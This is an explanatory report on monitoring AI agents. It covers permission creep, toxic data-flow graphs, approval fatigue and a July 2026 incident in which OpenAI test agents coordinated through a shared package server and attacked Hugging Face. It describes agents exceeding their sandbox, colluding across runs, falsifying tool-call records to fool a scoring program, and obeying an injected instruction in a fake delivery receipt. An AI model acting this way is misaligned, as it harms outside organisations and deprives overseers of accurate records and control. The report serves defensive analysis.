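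Anthropic's similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that customers store the conversations and receive alerts that contain no prompts or answers. Staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners cannot read the conversations.

These systems could help a company whose credentials have been stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. In one case, an attacker used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests appeared to the provider to come from a legitimate customer, but the company could have checked an alert against its own staff's work.

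An alert is less useful if it goes only to a customer who is running the campaign. If programs analyse each customer's records separately, they will also miss a campaign spread over many customers. Mistakes are harder to correct too, because OpenAI's staff cannot read the flagged text. A customer who wants to prove its work was legitimate may have to share the material that zero retention was meant to protect.

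Records can also be incomplete because an operator uses several providers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the six Chinese companies named by US agencies drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The virologists' platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Refusals are a useful warning sign, so this made Anthropic's records look more innocent, while the competitor received the sensitive requests without the rest of the project.

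No provider has records when an operator runs a model privately. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without an account. Investigators then have to rely on what the operator does elsewhere, such as sending phishing emails or creating fake profiles. A successful distillation campaign can also leave the provider without records. If a company trains a model on Claude's answers and runs it itself, Anthropic can't see how people use that model, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to it.

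## How do an AI agent's permissions build up, and how do logs reveal it?

A company can find permission creep more easily than a provider can find a hidden campaign, because the company can compare each agent's access list, which shows what the agent may do, with logs of what it has done. The gap between the two records widens if the agent keeps collecting grants (single access rights, such as permission to read a database) that it does not use.

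### Four ways in which access grows

| Process | Example | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody withdraws old grants | An agent keeps access to a delivery company's system after a trial ends | The access list grows, but use does not |
| The agent uses existing grants more widely | An agent edits orders when it only needs to read them | The logs contain new kinds of action, but the access list stays the same |
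| People approve more and check less | A user tells a coding agent to stop asking about commands | Standing approvals accumulate |
| The agent inherits rights | An agent logs in as the employee who built it | Actions appear under a person's name |

Permissions often outlast their purpose because few systems provide a way to end them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them during operation or let them expire. *MCP-38* (2026) describes the same problem in servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. New features bring requests for more access, but nobody reduces access when a feature is removed. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that several coding agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI,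 store users' approvals and apply them to later tasks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that even an agent that has stopped working may keep its credentials.

An agent can also make wider use of the permissions it already has. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave 11 models a choice of tools when a less powerful one was enough. Six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models chose such tools much more often after a weaker tool had failed, so a brief fault in one tool can cause a rise in the use of a stronger one.

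Inherited permissions are harder to find because they may not appear on the agent's own access list. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside sales and project software often run on employees' credentials. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from humans' (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). Without a separate identity for each agent, a log may show that an employee downloaded 10,000 customer records when an agent did it.

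Delegation causes a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent hands a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as a user message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still tell whether the user asked for it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results return.

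### Granted rights and used rights

The simplest measure of permission creep is the share of grants that an agent has not used in a recent period:

unused share = (grants held − grants used) / grants held.

Suppose a shop's agent starts in January with 12 grants and uses 11 of them. Its unused share is 1/12, or 8%. Six months later it holds 31 grants and has used 13 in the last 90 days, so the unused share is 18/31, or 58%. The shop recorded a reason for every grant.

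| Reason for the grants | Held | Used in the last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original work | 12 | 10 |
| Spring sale | 6 | 0 |
| Trial with a second delivery company | 5 | 0 |
| Cover for another agent during a fault | 5 | 0 |
| Refunds for business customers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 31 | 13 |

The sale and the trial then ended, the other agent went back to work, and the shop never withdrew those 16 grants.

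The share of an agent's access that goes unused depends on how finely the company counts that access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that connects to GitHub, a site for storing code, with an older type of access token. The token opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the company counts the token as a single grant, the agent has used 100% of its access.

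A plain count also gives permission to read opening hours the same weight as permission to change who has access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If the agent's 18 unused grants were 13 to read, 4 to write and 1 to administer, their total weight would be 34, and withdrawing the administrative grant would remove more than a quarter of it.

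A fall in the unused share can mean that an attacker has taken over the agent and started using its idle grants, so the company should also look for the first use of any powerful grant that has been idle for months.

### Use and need

Logs record what an agent used, which may differ from what it needed. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, avoided this problem by constructing tasks for which they knew the rights that each step required. They then measured an agent's excess access with the sum

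Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|,

where Aₜ is the set of rights the agent can reach at step t, Pₜ is the set it needs at that step, and |Aₜ \ Pₜ| is the number of rights in the first set but not in the second. Their simplest example is an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message.

| Step | All rights from the start | Rights added when needed | Rights that expire after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
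| Read | Read, change, send | Read | Read |
| Change | Read, change, send | Read, change | Change |
| Send | Read, change, send | Read, change, send | Send |
| Total excess | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Excess left over after last use | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Granting rights only when the agent needs them halves the total excess but doesn't reduce the leftover rights. The same happened across 12 longer tasks. When the agent got every right at the start, the average excess was 26, of which 13 was leftover. When it got rights as needed, the average excess was 13, all of it leftover. Under the third policy, there was no excess. A company that grants access only when it is needed may therefore have as much permission creep as one that grants everything at the start of a task.

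Yu and colleagues also ran one email task with a small language model, Qwen2 7B. After the model sent an approved message, it received a false delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in every run. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It completed its real task in every run.

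The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often expiry would stop an attack. It used one task and one model, and its system knew exactly which right each step needed, which a company would have to work out.

### Harmless rights that are dangerous together

An agent that can both read customer records and send email outside the company can leak those records. It could not do so directly if it could only read private data or only send data outside the company.

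The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of grants. Twelve grants form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, while 31 form 465 pairs and 4,495 groups of three. A manager who approves the thirty-first grant adds 30 pairs and 435 groups of three, and is unlikely to consider them all. Software that checks one tool call at a time can also miss harmful combinations, because every call in a harmful sequence can be authorised.

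Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in the same session: it processes untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule is a defence against prompt injection. If an agent has all three properties, hidden instructions in a spam email could get it to collect private messages and send them to the attacker.

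The shop's email agent needs all three rights because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and replies. The shop can't remove any of these rights, but it can narrow them. For example, the agent could reply freely to the address on the order but need a person's approval to write to any other address. Meta warns that people may approve such requests without checking them, and that the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes.

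The order in which an agent gains and loses permissions also matters. An agent might read customer records in the morning, lose that right at noon and gain the right to send email in the afternoon. No access list would show the two rights together, but the agent could still have the records in its working memory and email them. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session keep a record of every sensitive property it has had, and clear that record only when somebody discards the agent's memory.

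### Paths through agents, tools and data

A company can search for these combinations with a graph whose nodes are agents, tools and data stores. An arrow runs from one node to another if information can pass in that direction. Analysts mark which nodes hold private data, which bring in untrusted text and which can send information outside the company. A program then looks for routes from private data to a node that can send it outside, and checks whether untrusted text can reach an agent on that route.

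Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, calls this toxic flow analysis. Its software builds the graph from the tools installed on a computer and scores the dangerous routes. The method can also use records from running agents. *AgentFlow* (2026) instead builds a graph from an agent program's code and looks for cases where prompt text could affect the instructions the agent sends to a powerful tool.

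A dangerous route can run through several agents. Suppose one agent reads customer records and writes weekly summaries to a shared folder, and another reads the folder and sends newsletters. Neither agent holds both of the risky rights, but the graph contains the route

customer records → summary agent → shared folder → newsletter agent → outside email.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives rules for drawing such a graph. One agent can influence another if it can write to something that the other reads. If two agents can message each other, Parisel draws the influence in both directions, because even the answer to a delegated task may contain hidden instructions. The company then chooses a limit and keeps only the links whose potential reach exceeds it. Potential reach is based on how far apart the connected systems are and how sensitive they are.

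Most of the tools involved look harmless by themselves. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 27.2% offered at least one tool that could form part of a data-theft route, though most offered only a single capability. Reviewing each server before installation would therefore miss many of the routes that appear when an agent uses several servers together.

The graph shows every route data could take, so in a large company it may contain thousands that no data has ever taken. Logs help to rank these routes. If traces show that the newsletter agent opens the summaries every Monday, that route deserves attention before one through a folder nobody reads. Parisel's theory is supported only by a worked example, and it is not yet clear how many false alarms such graphs would produce in practice.

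### How often people approve

Coding agents provide the best data on user approval, because many of them ask the user before they run a command. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they seem to read some requests more closely than others.

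Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, which may partly explain the low overall rate. It is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, which suggests that frequent requests wear down people's attention.

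Many users also give permission in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a user might allow every Python program to avoid approving the same harmless test again, but this allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

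Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined millions of interactions, found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic notes that the default setting required manual approval, so some of the shift away from it may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

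In a user study reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people became less willing to grant access after an agent made mistakes. If people also become more willing when an agent makes few mistakes, users will give better agents more access.

A company can track approval rates, decision times and standing rules for each team. None of these measures shows whether people would notice a dangerous request. To find out, the company has to insert harmless test requests, as Anthropic did.

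Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a classifier, a program that judges each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic made the classifier the default in August 2026, citing the comparison with the testers among other results. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to important systems.

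### Surveys of over-privileged agents

Surveys suggest that excessive access is common, but they record what managers believe, not what access agents have. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 65% of companies in a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) adds that 94% were confident that their agents stayed within scope, although only 32.7% had limited agents to the access they needed. Much of that confidence was poorly supported, since 46% could not fully track what their agents had done in the previous 30 days.

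Many organisations that use AI agents seem not to have reviewed access permissions. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports a study by the software company Syskit in which 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* gives figures from Teleport, which sells access-control software. Among organisations with over-privileged AI, 76% reported incidents, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what was needed. The comparison does not show that excess access caused the difference, because an organisation that has just had an incident is more likely to examine its permissions and find them excessive. Teleport's overall total also includes strongly suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones.

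Measurements from access records are more reliable than opinions, but the best-known ones cover older kinds of software. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Agents may do better or worse, but they run on the same infrastructure, so they probably have the same problem.

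### Tools in cloud platforms

Cloud companies already offer services that automatically compare the permissions granted with the permissions used. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a service that checks every user and role (a set of permissions that people or programs can take on) against Amazon's activity logs. The service lists the roles, passwords, keys and individual permissions that nobody has used for 90 days, repeats the check every 24 hours and can draft a narrower set of permissions.

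The service doesn't distinguish between agents that share a role. If one of five agents uses a permission, the service counts it as used, even if the other four don't need it. The 90-day period is also fixed, although customers who set up their own AWS analyser can choose a different one. A permission that an agent uses on one day a year, for the annual accounts, would appear unused about 75% of the time.

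When someone uses an idle permission again, AWS closes the finding. This makes sense for tidying up access, but a hijacked agent's first use of an old permission would also close the finding. A security team therefore needs a separate alert for when an agent uses an idle permission.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, examines agents' behaviour. Simple statistical models scan all of an agent's sessions for unusual ones, which a language model then examines in depth (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). A further layer analyses individual tool calls, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. The system has a category for abuse of identity and privileges, which includes unauthorised actions that arise when one agent trusts another.

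In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent repeats the request until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent is allowed to read the inventory and causes no errors, so only its pattern of use is unusual. Comparing the rights it was granted with those it used would not reveal this pattern.

Google's system runs after the agent has acted, which avoids slowing the agent down but means that data may already have left by the time the system runs. It also works only for agents built with Google's development kit, running on its platform and configured to record prompts and answers. Other agents do not appear in the list, so a short list of monitored agents may be falsely reassuring. Because the system analyses behaviour, it would not flag an agent with 18 unused grants until the agent used one.

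### Remedies and their costs

Expiry dates deal most directly with leftover grants. If the shop had set expiry dates on the 16 grants it gave its agent for the sale, the trial and the cover work, the agent would now hold 15 grants, 2 of them (13%) unused. However, a grant may expire in the middle of a task. Frequent renewals also mean more approval requests, and people who receive many requests check them less carefully.

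Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to reduce that burden. An agent keeps a small permanent set of rights and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner has set beforehand. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills over time. Powerful rights cost more, and so do rights that bring the agent closer to a forbidden combination, by a factor of

1 / (1 − share of the combination already held or requested).

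The system applies a factor of 1.5 when an agent has one of Meta's three properties and 3 when it has two, and it refuses the third. The agent can see these factors when it plans its work, so it could choose a route with a lower factor or give up a permission early. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would do this reliably.

Task-scoped credentials are narrower still. An agent refunding order 5512 might receive a credential that lets it pay that customer up to £30 and do nothing else. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave people broad roles because they could not issue new rights for every task, but that software can work out the rights an agent needs from the text of its task. The paper found this feasible. It also points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is.

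The text may be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt could contain requests for more than the user intended. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Small error rates add up over a task, so a system that wrongly refused 0.5% of steps would wrongly refuse at least one step in about 5% of ten-step tasks (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

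Periodic review can catch grants without an expiry date and combinations that nobody considered, but it takes time. A company with 200 agents like the shop's would have 6,200 grants to review, which would take more than 500 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing the 3,600 unused grants first would cut the initial work to 300 hours, and starting with those that are powerful or on a risky route would cut it further. Withdrawing a grant can also break something, and Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* describes preventing this as harder than finding the grant to withdraw. Sonrai sells software for this problem, but the difficulty is real, because a log of the last 90 days does not show what an agent will need next month.

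That difficulty is most serious for permissions meant for emergencies. The shop's agent may have the right to suspend all refunds during an outbreak of fraud, but not use it for two years. In the logs, this right looks the same as one left over from the delivery trial. The shop can tell them apart only if it records the purpose and owner of each grant when it approves them.

The agent does not need to hold most emergency rights permanently. The owner can approve them in advance, let the agent activate them for an hour at a time, and have each activation alert a person. This can fail if the agent has already used up its budget, or if the system that issues credentials breaks down in the same emergency. The shop should exempt emergency rights from the budget and rehearse their use. Rehearsals also leave a recent entry in the logs.

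The shop may reasonably leave the right in place if even a short delay would do serious damage. The case for leaving it is stronger for the right to stop refunds than for the right to pay them, because a hijacked agent could do less harm by stopping refunds.

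## What do pooled logs show about agents acting together?

A company can keep every agent's permissions to a minimum and still miss what several agents do together, because one agent can leave information where another will find it. Suppose one agent finds a password and saves it in a shared folder, a second uses the password to copy private files to a public website, and a third downloads them. The third agent's transcript contains only a download from a public website.

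In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the attack mentions an agent that read data from Hugging Face's servers without breaking into them, because other agents had already copied the data to a public dataset. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that volunteered to crash the programs on which their own tasks depended. They did this to help other agents learn how the test system would react, but anyone who saw only the commands would probably take them for a mistake.

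Four kinds of pooled signal can reveal such a group.

| Signal | Example from July 2026 | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared destinations | Agents stored files in the same outside account | Many tasks need the same website |
| Writes to a common store | Agents created directories on a server that supplied software packages | The server saves a copy of each package an agent downloads |
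| Similar actions at the same time | Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face within hours | A new batch of tests has started |
| Reuse of another agent's output | Agents used access keys that another agent had found | Both agents found the keys on the same public page |

Linking these signals to particular agents was harder because OpenAI had given many of them the same login for the package server.

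### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests measured hacking skills, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. It launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 used the package server as a message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

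Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to trick the scoring program. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble from April onwards.

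| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server | OpenAI's investigators identified it later |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking others for a missing file | OpenAI's investigators identified it later |
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
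| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced the scan to agents using a message board but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the package server fail | An alert led staff to an unauthorised administrator account; they rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
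| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests within six hours |

OpenAI had relevant logs, and its staff saw the message board at least twice before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Rebuilding the server erased the messages as a side effect, and the agents had a new board within three days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision of 27 June, which was a failure of judgement rather than detection.

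Agents gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and responders discovered this nine days later. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and nine days later, on 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The alert of 19 July had no apparent link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found the link when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

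The companies' records do not fully agree. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the first command with full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first such access at 11:34. If both times refer to the same sandbox, at least one company's record is incomplete.

A program that simply counted the agents creating directories on the package server could have raised the alarm earlier. In the three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. The program would have recorded these agents more than two days before Hugging Face's servers first leaked data.

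A single transcript could also have been enough for a first alarm, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Working out how many agents were involved and how they influenced one another required pooled logs. At the height of the attack, for example, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

### How investigators rebuilt the events

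Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of some 6,000 files, and only about 63,000 were separate messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

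OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 that contained the message board's address, including some from the first set. The second search was better suited to studying the group because it could also find agents that had helped without breaking into anything.

To check for missing agents, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because most transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of that activity. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, which the transcripts lacked.

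Some of the records were false because agents had tampered with tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, for example by making a command return a false result. They had learned to replace part of the program that runs their tools, so even that program's record of a tool's outcome could be false. Their reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the automated scoring program, not human reviewers. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler cases.

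OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors use a different record. Either way, a company needs a second record that agents cannot access, such as a log of network traffic kept on a separate machine.

The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. They spent most of it on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which searched the records repeatedly and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but doubted they would have detected it.

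This investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. Fortune (2026) reports that the company set the terms. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore comes largely from OpenAI's own report.

### Changes to monitoring

Before the attack, OpenAI used programs to read agents' reasoning, but mainly in internal coding work. It is now extending them to all work where models can use tools, including training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of these serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff following that rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June.

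The rule makes false alarms a burden on staff. If 20,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly raised a serious alert about 0.1% of them, staff would have to disprove 20 alerts, each within 30 minutes.

OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this assessment after it knew what the agents had done, so a different kind of misbehaviour could be harder to detect. The company is also adding sensors and tripwires, and building tools to stop all tests of one kind at once. It will treat unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs as a reason to escalate, though the report gives little detail on how monitors will recognise it.

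OpenAI later analysed pooled records from millions of training and test runs. It found that during one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply while the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

### Traces on public websites

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's logs found other groups of agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 agent posts on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to Fortune, they also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with OpenAI. They inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut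 them down. OpenAI later acknowledged the episode and admitted it had not disclosed it.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a Transluce study by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), used a different public record, from a security service that scans web addresses. Agents could visit a page indirectly by submitting its address and reading the result. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and they divided their evidence into higher and moderate confidence.

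| Period | Activity | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Bursts of requests for theme-park statistics and Thai government data | Weaker; the methods were simple, and other agents may have been responsible |
| From 6 March 2026 | Attempts to get round access limits, starting with a search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics | Stronger; the method became more elaborate as each attempt failed |
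| May and June 2026 | Attempts to hack three providers of public data | Stronger; the researchers directly linked two of the three to the group on DseWiki |

The evidence linking the agents in the scan records to those on DseWiki is their shared targets, tactics and timing. Both groups sought many of the same data sources, and their activity collapsed on the same day. The timing is useful evidence because a change at either website would not explain a collapse at both. The targets are weaker evidence, since unrelated users may also want public statistics. OpenAI had already confirmed that the DseWiki agents were its own, so the only uncertain step in tracing the scans to the company was the link between the two groups.

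The records omit private scans and activity elsewhere, so they cannot show how many agents were involved. None of the three hacking attempts appears to have succeeded, but the researchers could not rule out success by another route. They also considered whether agents had learned these methods over several training runs. The growing sophistication fits that explanation but does not prove it, and only OpenAI's training records could settle it.

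One of the targets was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On the day the study appeared, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had entered a government health-data portal. Cable and colleagues thought the two cases probably overlapped, but Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that they were separate. The announcement therefore does not directly confirm the study's findings.

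### The search of old logs

After the attack, OpenAI began searching its logs for similar behaviour. By mid-September it had found roughly two dozen incidents, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, and the number was still rising. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported a group of disclosures on 16 September and a new internal process for reporting problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported four more in October, including two that OpenAI rated as critical.

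Other published totals count organisations or episodes rather than incidents. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. One incident can affect several organisations, and many episodes may be harmless or belong to the same incident.

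Some delays were much longer than nine days. Agents entered the Australian health-data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. It did not discover another June intrusion, into a New South Wales government website, until 29 September. By then, a company that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted every record from June.

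Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI has 50 petabytes of records to review. At 10 million requests a day, the provider in the earlier storage example would take about 270 years to accumulate that much. Three months of review at $500,000 a day would cost about $45 million.

Volume may not be the only reason for the delay. Reuters had earlier reported that company lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI denies this. Outsiders discovered many of the incidents first. Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their own agents only after the attack prompted them to search. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

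### Isolation or better monitoring

Better isolation might have prevented the attack even without better monitoring. The agents could exchange messages because they shared a server, and Dubach argues that the important lesson is about the system's design, which let a permitted service become a route to the internet. Alerts on 27 June and 5 July had already given staff a chance to intervene. Isolation also doesn't depend on someone recognising a new kind of misbehaviour in time. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of servers.

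But OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents. When it rebuilt the package server on 6 July, it blocked the faults it knew about, but agents reached the internet again less than two days later. A company can learn that a barrier has failed only by testing it or monitoring what crosses it.

This kind of monitoring can be simple. If agents should never create their own files on a package server, the first such file is a reason to investigate. OpenAI's records contain one such file from 20 April, 82 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

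Isolation would probably have mattered more for the hacking tests, because agents working alone did not need a shared server where they could leave messages. OpenAI has since removed the package server from that research environment and restricted outgoing connections. Isolation is less useful for agents that need the web. The agents in the urlquery records seem to have been looking up ordinary statistics, a task that would have been impossible without internet access.
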